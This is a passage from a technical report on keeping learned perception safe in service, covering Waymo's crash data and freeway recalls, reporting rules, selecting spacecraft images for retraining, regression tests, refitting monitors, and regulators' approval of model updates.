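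Retraining makes sense when the fault is in the model and engineers have images that show it. It doesn't help with a dirty lens, and it is too slow for an emergency, so the operator still has to restrict or ground the old version until the new one is approved. The conditions for resuming operation should also be set in advance, because pressure to resume will be strong once the system has stopped.

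### Waymo's average

Driverless cars provide the best public record of how such a system performs in service. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. Over that distance, Waymo's rate amounts to about 182 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,023 expected at the human rate.

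The human benchmark adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The figures describe the whole vehicle, including its several kinds of sensor and its planning software, so they do not show how accurate its learned perception is.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, independently reaches a similar conclusion. The researchers read the reports of crashes between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

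Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varied by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

Waymo's own injury figures rank the cities differently, with 90% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix. The two sources cover different periods and kinds of crash. Waymo also weights its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which probably raises the human crash rate it uses for San Francisco. An indicator therefore needs a fixed definition and benchmark before anyone can use it to identify a trend.

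### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes even while these averages were good. The first two rows below come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The autumn counts come from the later recall, as described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

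| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | New limits after a meeting the next day, then a recall; new software from 16 June; freeway driving resumed from 25 June |
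| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | See below |
| 9 November | Three more | California's freeway ban on 11 November, then a nationwide pause and another recall |

Waymo said the May entries happened because the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Only the first is a perception failure. The June software was meant to correct both and to slow the cars when they might be in a construction zone.

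California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after two incidents in early November, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The department called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard". Before it lifts the ban, it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

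Two recalls followed, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and its interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

The crash average could not have given warning of this. Waymo says none of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or injury, so none counts as an injury crash. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways. Even if all 24 entries in the table had caused injury crashes, adding them to the June total would only have changed the reduction from 82% to about 80%. An indicator tied to the claim "the car stays out of closed lanes" would have recorded every one of them.

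A cumulative average also reacts slowly when crashes do increase. If the injury-crash rate had doubled over the last 10 million miles, the total would have risen by about seven crashes, and the reduction would have been 81.5% instead of 82.2%. A CUSUM test on recent miles would be much more sensitive.

Waymo restricted freeway driving soon after each of the spring clusters. In the autumn, eight incidents occurred over five weeks, and its cars were still entering closed lanes on 9 November. The threshold Waymo used isn't public, but a rule that responds only to clusters would miss incidents spread out like these.

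The evidence for resuming in June may also have been too weak. Showing with 95% confidence that a fix has cut the rate of entries to a tenth requires as much driving without an entry as would have produced 30 at the old rate. If the 13 spring entries were independent, that is 2.3 times the driving that produced them. But they happened on only three dates, and if each date counts as one event, the requirement rises to ten times that driving. Nobody should collect that evidence with driverless cars on open freeways. Staged closures, simulation and tests with a specialist at the wheel are safer sources, and Waymo has continued its tests with specialists during the ban.

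NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that in April an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall (2026), which covered 3,791 systems, describes an interim remedy of tighter weather limits and updated maps. This remedy restricts the ODD, which a company can do much faster than it can deploy a retrained model.

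### Rules on reporting

A federal order has required companies to report crashes to American regulators since 2021. No national rule requires them to report mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. They also read every crash report, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

In June 2025, NHTSA raised the threshold for a reportable crash. Teoh and colleagues had judged only 22% of the earlier incidents serious enough that a person might have reported them to the police. The number of reports could therefore fall steeply in mid-2025 without any change in the driving. Redefining an alarm would create the same false trend for an airline, so the airline should count alarms under both definitions for a while.

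United Nations rules tie monitoring more closely to approval. Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, in force since January 2021, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents in service and report critical ones to the approval authority. WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, set June 2026 as its target for adopting a broader regulation on automated driving that would include in-service monitoring and reporting. New UN regulations usually take at least six months to enter into force after adoption, so even on that schedule, this one would not apply before about the end of 2026. Manufacturers should check the outcome of the vote and which countries apply the rules, since some, including the United States, do not use the UN approval system.

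### Aircraft and spacecraft

A comparable record for learned perception in aircraft would need to include the number of approaches, the number of wrong positions and a benchmark, all from routine service. Small trials such as Durand and colleagues' nine flights can't provide such a record.

Aviation has a good basis for building such a record. Many airlines routinely analyse flight data, and the FAA runs a programme that pools safety data from different operators. But these data are largely confidential, and ordinary flight recorders do not store the camera images that engineers would need to explain a detector's errors.

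In the spacecraft studies, SPEED+ contains no images from orbit, and Hobbs and colleagues' flight did not test perception. Each mission makes few approaches, so operators would have to pool results across missions to estimate a failure rate. The pooled rate would be hard to apply to the next mission because satellites, cameras and networks differ.

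## Retraining the model and approving the new version

Once an operator decides to retrain the model, training is only part of the work. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, divide the life of a learned component into four stages: managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Data from operation go back into the first stage, so an update repeats the other three as well. In practice, the cycle runs roughly like this:

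1. Flag images that the current version may be getting wrong.
2. Store them and send them to the engineers.
3. Label them with the right answer.
4. Retrain the model.
5. Retest it together with its monitors.
6. Get approval for the new version.
7. Install it.
8. Keep the old version ready in case the new one does worse.

An airline can collect and label new images fairly easily. It can retrieve the images after each flight, then use the aircraft's GPS position and a survey of the runway to calculate where the runway's corners should have appeared. The airline may still need permission to use the images. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants operators to use pilot-generated data only with the pilots' collective consent.

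### What a satellite can send, label and compute

Almost every step is harder for a spacecraft. With the link from the previous section, it can send about seven uncompressed images during a ten-minute pass over a ground station, or 14 a day with two passes. If its camera takes an image every ten seconds during a two-hour approach, it collects 720 images and can send only about 2% of them that day.

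Someone then has to fit a three-dimensional model of the satellite to each image by hand. At five minutes per image, labeling 1,000 images takes 83 hours.

Engineers must also upload the new model to the spacecraft. A network with 10 million parameters of four bytes each takes up 40 MB, and sending it at 10 kbit/s takes nearly nine hours, spread over 53 passes. If engineers retrain only 1% of the parameters and send just those, the upload takes about five minutes.

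Retraining on board avoids the upload but needs computing power. Training on an image takes roughly three times as much computation as producing an estimate from it. Training on ten new images 200 times each would therefore take about as much computation as 6,000 estimates, or 100 minutes on a processor that takes a second for each estimate.

These limits make the first step the most important, because the spacecraft must select which images to send before an engineer has seen any of them.

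### Scoring how much an image could teach the model

In 2022, Banerjee and colleagues made an early attempt to run this cycle, from flagging to retraining, and score it on both accuracy and labelling cost. Their images come from a simulation built for ExoRomper, an experiment on the small satellite Slingshot 1 in which cameras watch a movable model spacecraft.

The score comes from an existing method called SCOD. It measures how much the network's output for a new image would change if the network's parameters changed without worsening its fit to the training images. A high score means that many parameter values fit the training images equally well but give different outputs for the new image, so the training data are not enough to determine the output.

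The calculation starts with Fisher information, which measures how sharply the network's predictions respond to small changes in its parameters. If *F* is the average Fisher information over *M* training images, the remaining uncertainty in the parameters is:

*V* = (*M* × *F* + *I* / ε²)⁻¹

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and ε describes how widely the parameters could have varied before training. For a new image, the network computes its answer, then runs backwards to find *J*, the change in the output for a small change in each parameter. If the output has a standard deviation σ, the image's own Fisher information is *F*ₓ = *J*ᵀ*J* / σ², and up to a constant factor:

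uncertainty ≈ trace(*F*ₓ × *V*)

Suppose a network has two parameters and one output, σ and ε both equal 1, and the training images supply 99 units of information about the first parameter and none about the second. The variances in *V* are then 1/100 and 1. An image whose output depends mostly on the first parameter, with *J* = (2, 0.1), scores 4 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.05. An image with *J* = (0.1, 2) scores about 4.0, because its output depends mostly on the second parameter, which the training images gave no information about.

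For a network with 10 million parameters, *V* would have 100 trillion entries, so SCOD uses a compressed approximation that engineers prepare in advance.

If the training data firmly support a wrong answer for an image, for example because of labeling errors, the score is low and the spacecraft does not send the image to the ground for correction. Engineers should therefore reserve part of the downlink for randomly chosen images.

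### Choosing a varied set

Sending the highest-scoring images can waste the budget on near-duplicates. If ten images show the Earth behind the satellite and one shows lens flare, the ten may all score higher and use up the budget, so the network learns nothing about flare.

Banerjee and colleagues' own contribution, DS-SCOD, chooses images as a group. It describes what image *i* would teach the network by the vector *L*ᵢ = *J*ᵢ / σ. Two images with similar vectors would adjust the same parameters, so labelling both adds little. The algorithm gives each image a weight *c*ᵢ and minimises:

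‖Σ *L*ᵢ − Σ *c*ᵢ*L*ᵢ‖²

The first sum is what the network would learn if every image were labelled, and the second is what it would learn from the chosen images. The weights *c*ᵢ cannot be negative, and Σ *c*ᵢ‖*L*ᵢ‖ must equal Σ ‖*L*ᵢ‖. The same quantity can be written as (1 − *c*)ᵀ*K*(1 − *c*), where each entry of *K* is the product *L*ᵢ · *L*ⱼ and measures how much two images overlap. The solver adds at most one image per step, so stopping after *k* steps selects at most *k* images to label.

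Suppose two Earth images each have *L* = (0, 3), a flare image has *L* = (2, 0), and the budget is two labels. Labelling all three images would give (2, 6). If both parameters are equally uncertain, the Earth images score highest, but choosing those two can only reach (0, 8), which leaves a squared gap of 8. Choosing the flare image with a weight of 1 and one Earth image with a weight of 2, so that it represents both Earth images, gives exactly (2, 6).

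### What the test found

Banerjee and colleagues started with the pose network they had trained on 300 black-space images. They gave it 100 batches of 20 images. The batches mixed black space, Earth backgrounds and lens flare, and failing pixels grew to cover as much as a tenth of the image. After each batch, the algorithm chose images to label, the benchmark supplied their true poses, and the network trained on those images for 200 rounds. They measured the error on each batch before the network trained on any of it.

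They put the results on a scale where labelling nothing scores 0% and labelling everything scores 100%, and varied the budget from 5% to 75% of each batch:

- Random choice improved the network, since any regular retraining helped it adapt.
- Choosing the most uncertain images did better on average for the same budget.
- Choosing a varied set did best. It matched labelling everything while using about half the labels, or roughly 1,000 of the 2,000 images.

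The varied method used its full budget when that budget was 10–25%. With larger budgets it never labelled more than 60%, because the remaining images added too little. It sometimes scored slightly above 100%, which the researchers attributed to randomness in training, so a difference of a few points between the methods is little evidence that one is better.

The gains came from the Earth backgrounds and lens flare. In a separate test on black space alone, retraining made hardly any difference, since the network had already learned from such images.

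### What the test left out

The result suggests that choosing images carefully can roughly halve the amount of labelling. The test did not include several things that a safety argument requires.

All the images were simulated and all the labels were perfect. A person who labels a dark photograph by fitting a model of the satellite to it will sometimes choose the mirrored pose if the satellite is nearly symmetrical, and a network trained on that label would learn the mistake. An engineer also can't tell from a score of "100%" whether the pose was off by 1° or 10°.

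Each batch's labels arrived before the next batch. If failing pixels grew steadily to 10% over the 100 batches and labels took 20 batches to come back, each new version would suit a camera with 2 percentage points fewer failing pixels than the real one.

The network could also change after every batch without approval. That allows up to 100 versions, and reviewing each one for two weeks would take nearly four years. A real mission would probably collect images for a few larger updates, and half the labels might no longer be enough on that schedule.

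The lowest budget tested was 5%, while the spacecraft in the earlier example could send 2%. Banerjee and colleagues list delayed labels and forgetting as future work.

### Retraining on the ground or on board

In 2023, Park and D'Amico proposed another way to label images, called online supervised training. During the approach, the spacecraft labels its own images with the pose from a Kalman filter, and the network trains on those labels. The filter's pose is usually better than the network's estimate from one image. This method requires no human labelling or data transfer to Earth.

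This adjustment improved the network in tests on laboratory images of simulated approaches, provided the network had received images of the satellite from a variety of directions. SPNv2, an earlier network from the same researchers, makes a smaller adjustment that needs no labels and changes only the layers that rescale its internal values.

The weakness is that the labels partly come from the network they are supposed to correct. The filter averages out random errors but passes on consistent ones. If the filter starts from a mirrored pose and settles there, training teaches the network to report that pose with more confidence. Disagreement between the network and the filter is also one of the few signs of trouble available on board, and training reduces it. After such an update, the filter's check may look better even though the true error is unchanged.

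Better training before launch also removes much of the need to adapt the model on arrival in orbit, judging by Church and Nikolian's results on laboratory photographs. It doesn't help with later changes, though, such as failing pixels or a broken panel.

When a mission can wait, retraining on the ground is better because engineers there have the original training data, the full test set and time to look at the failures. As a compromise, the spacecraft could train 1% of the parameters on board and send those 100,000 numbers down for testing before it uses them. Sending them at 100 kbit/s takes 32 seconds, less than half the time needed for one uncompressed image.

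### Forgetting

A retrained network can get worse at things it used to do well, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same parameters serve many conditions, so training on hazy images alone may change values the network needs in clear air. Banerjee and colleagues' test could not have revealed this forgetting, because all three kinds of image stayed in the mixture throughout.

The simplest remedy is to mix old images with the new ones during retraining. This is easy on the ground, and a spacecraft could store a few hundred old images.

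Another remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the old data. For parameters *w*ᵢ, it minimises:

error on new images + λ × Σ *F*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − old *w*ᵢ)²

*F*ᵢ is again the Fisher information from the old training images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-parameter example, the penalty factors are 99 and 0, so the first parameter stays almost fixed and the second can move freely. The penalty works only if the model can learn the new condition with parameters that the old conditions didn't need. Neither remedy is guaranteed to prevent forgetting, so engineers still have to test for it.

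### A regression test

Suppose engineers retrain the runway detector on hazy approaches, then run both versions on the same 10,000 images:

| Condition | Images | Old version wrong | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, high sun | 6,000 | 120 (2.0%) | 90 (1.5%) |
| Haze | 2,000 | 240 (12.0%) | 100 (5.0%) |
| Wet runway | 1,000 | 50 (5.0%) | 40 (4.0%) |
| Low sun | 1,000 | 30 (3.0%) | 70 (7.0%) |
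| All | 10,000 | 440 (4.4%) | 300 (3.0%) |

Average accuracy rises from 95.6% to 97.0%, and three of the four conditions improve. In low sun, errors more than double.

The new version of the detector could be more dangerous overall, even though it makes about a third fewer errors. Suppose the monitor misses half of the errors in low sun and 0.5% of the others, as in an earlier example. It then accepts about 17 wrong answers from the old version and about 36 from the new one, so the residual hazard roughly doubles.

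Because both versions were tested on the same images, engineers can compare them using only the images where their results differ. In low sun, the new version might correct 10 old errors and introduce 50 new ones. If the versions were equally good and the images independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million tests. With only 50 low-sun images, engineers would expect about 1.5 errors from the old version and 3.5 from the new, too few to show which is better. The test set therefore needs enough images of each condition that matters to the safety argument.

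The developer should set a limit for every condition before seeing the results. Keeping a fixed collection of past failures also helps the developer notice if a corrected fault returns in a later version.

Test results become less reliable when developers repeatedly use the same images to choose between models. Suppose a developer trains 20 candidate models, all with a true error rate of 3%, and picks the one that scores best on 1,000 images. If the candidates fail on different images, the winner's measured error rate will be about 2%, just by luck. The final test should use images that weren't used to choose the model, and each update needs some new ones.

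### Refitting the monitors

A new version can also make a monitor's settings wrong, even if the monitor's code is untouched. How much work this causes depends on what the monitor uses:

| Monitor | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Rules on position and attitude | Keep, unless the ODD changes |
| Limits on image properties | Refit if the new training images cover a wider range, and test the detector in the added range |
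| Boxes or distances on internal values | Rebuild from the new network |
| SCOD uncertainty score | Recalculate *V* for the new parameters and data |
| Integrity check | Check that the predicted σ still matches the errors |
| Conformal margin | Recalculate on images not used for retraining |
| Monitor trained on degraded images | Relabel the images using the new network's errors, then retrain the monitor |
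| Comparison with an independent sensor | Keep, but check its tolerance |

Some of these faults look like improvements. With its threshold at 9.2, the integrity check has a false alarm rate of 1%, and in the earlier threshold example it caught 60% of the detector's errors. If the new version makes errors of the same size but overstates σ by 25%, every sum of squares falls by a factor of 1.56. False alarms drop below 0.1%, so engineers who watched only the alarm rate would think the update had gone well, but the check now catches only 45% of the errors.

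### How much old evidence survives

Retraining restarts the count of failure-free landings. The fleet of 100 aircraft needed about 20 months to collect enough of them for the landing budget, so if the developer released an update every year, the fleet would never reach the required number.

Engineers can recover part of this evidence from recorded images. When the detector runs in the background, its output doesn't affect the flight, so the camera would have recorded the same images whichever version was installed. Engineers can therefore run the new version on images from old approaches and compare its output with the stored GPS positions. This works only if the airline kept the images from whole approaches, including the uneventful ones. At 860 MB each, 300,000 approaches take about 260 TB, which is practical to store on the ground, although the fleet would have to unload about 430 GB a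 day.

Rerunning recorded approaches cannot provide an independent test if their images were used in training, and old recordings do not show new markings or the effects of lenses aging since then. Only flights where the detector ran in the background are suitable, because when it steered the aircraft, a different output would have changed the flight path and the images that followed.

Most of the evidence for the fallback still applies, because the aircraft flies a go-around the same way whatever triggered it. Engineers need to recheck the time budget if the new network takes longer to process each image.

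### Approving each change to a frozen model

Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic start from a frozen model. Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper covers models trained offline and frozen at approval, and excludes learning in operation. The agency's 2025 proposal takes the same position. Halldale quotes the agency as saying that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Developers are to train new versions offline and introduce them through controlled, documented changes. Proposed Issue 3 adds reinforcement learning, but this training method does not imply that the model keeps learning in flight.

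The FAA wants separate assurance methods for "learned AI", which is static in operation, and "learning AI", which adapts. Learned AI can be assured during design and validation, according to the agency's roadmap, as quoted by Urban Air Mobility News. A retrained detector would presumably be treated as a new version and go through the same process. The agency says learning AI "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance" (quoted in *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, Military & Aerospace Electronics), which could weaken its original safety case.

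The FAA also holds the designer responsible for whether a system meets its requirements. If the model adapted on board, the designer would be responsible for parameters that nobody had examined.

Under Part 21, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and major otherwise. An approved design organisation can normally approve its own minor changes, while major ones generally need EASA's approval. The size of a model update is a poor guide to its class, because changing 1% of a network's parameters can alter its output on every image. If a wrong output could cause a guidance error, the developer should expect the change to count as major.

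The best argument for assessing each change is that it keeps the approved, tested and installed versions identical. Investigators can therefore rerun the exact model on the recorded images after an incident. In September 2026, EASA told Asia-Pacific regulators that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates, and listed configuration control among the evidence to look for.

The argument against it is that a version with a known fault stays in service while approval is pending. The added risk depends on whether the operator can avoid the fault. Suppose approval takes six months, the fleet makes 500 landings a day, and an aircraft needs the backup on 1 landing in 1,000. If the fault affects one airport with 1% of the traffic, withdrawing the detector there means that about one landing will need the backup and not have it. If ageing cameras affect every airport, the figure is about 90. Slow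 approval also encourages developers to combine many changes in one release, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a new error.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

American medical regulators allow another route. Under a law passed in 2022, the Food and Drug Administration can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan, by the method described there, without a new application for each. The agency's guidance of December 2024 asks for three parts, which for the runway detector might look like this:

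| Part of the plan | Possible content for the runway detector |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retraining for new runway markings at airports already in the ODD; same network design, camera and outputs |
| Modification protocol | Sources of new images; separate test approaches; a limit for every condition; refitted monitors; 20,000 background approaches; conditions for going back |
| Impact assessment | Possible harm from forgetting, wrong labels or a weakened monitor, and how the protocol would detect each |

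A new camera, flight in fog or a more critical use would fall outside this plan and need a full assessment.

This approach allows faster updates while keeping each version fixed between them. The regulator has already examined the test that each version must pass. Agreeing on the test before the results exist also makes it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result.

Aviation already does something similar with navigation databases, which suppliers update every 28 days under approved processes without recertifying the equipment that reads them. But an engineer can check a runway's coordinates against the official survey. A network's parameters can't be checked this way because they have no individual correct values, so the plan has to rely entirely on testing the finished model.

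If a plan for approving updates lets each version be up to 10% worse than the last in any condition, ten updates could leave the model 2.6 times as bad as the original in that condition. The plan should therefore compare each new version with the one the regulator originally approved. It also needs to limit the number of attempts, and the developer should report the failed ones. If an unsafe candidate has a 5% chance of passing, a developer who can submit ten of them has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through, if the tests are independent.

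A plan can also miss effects that nobody foresaw. In the regression example, the new version would have passed a protocol that tested clear air, haze and wet runways but not low sun. An assessor reviewing that particular change might have asked about low sun.

For learned perception in aircraft, assessing each change is the sensible starting point, because there is no record yet of how often retraining causes new faults. A developer could collect that record on low-criticality functions. In another passage quoted by Urban Air Mobility News, the FAA calls small uncrewed aircraft ideal for gaining early experience with AI. After several updates that behaved as predicted, a narrow plan for new markings would be reasonable. A spacecraft's customer can agree to such a plan in the contract from the start, and has more reason to do so because a full review between two approaches may be impossible.

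### Installing the new version and keeping a way back

The model, its monitor settings and its calibrated margins belong in one package with one version number. If an installer updates the model but leaves the old monitor settings, the aircraft flies with a combination that nobody tested.

Before the switch, the old and new versions can run side by side on ordinary approaches. Engineers then examine only the approaches on which the two disagree. This is far less work than checking every approach, but it won't reveal errors that both versions make. The operator can then install the new version on a few aircraft first. Five aircraft with five landings a day each make 300 landings in 12 days. If the new version fails on 1% of landings, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in that time, but 300 landings provide little evidence about rarer failures.

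A spacecraft should keep the old package in protected memory and return to it automatically if the new one fails its start-up tests, or if ground controllers don't confirm the change within a set time. It should switch only while holding at a safe distance. Changing networks during an approach could make the pose estimate jump, and the filter might reject the new measurements.

Going back to the old version does not restore the old level of safety if conditions have changed. The old version still has the fault that prompted the update, and the camera may have lost more pixels since engineers last tested that version. The operator should therefore decide in advance under which restrictions the old version may fly again, and when it is safer to fly with no detector.
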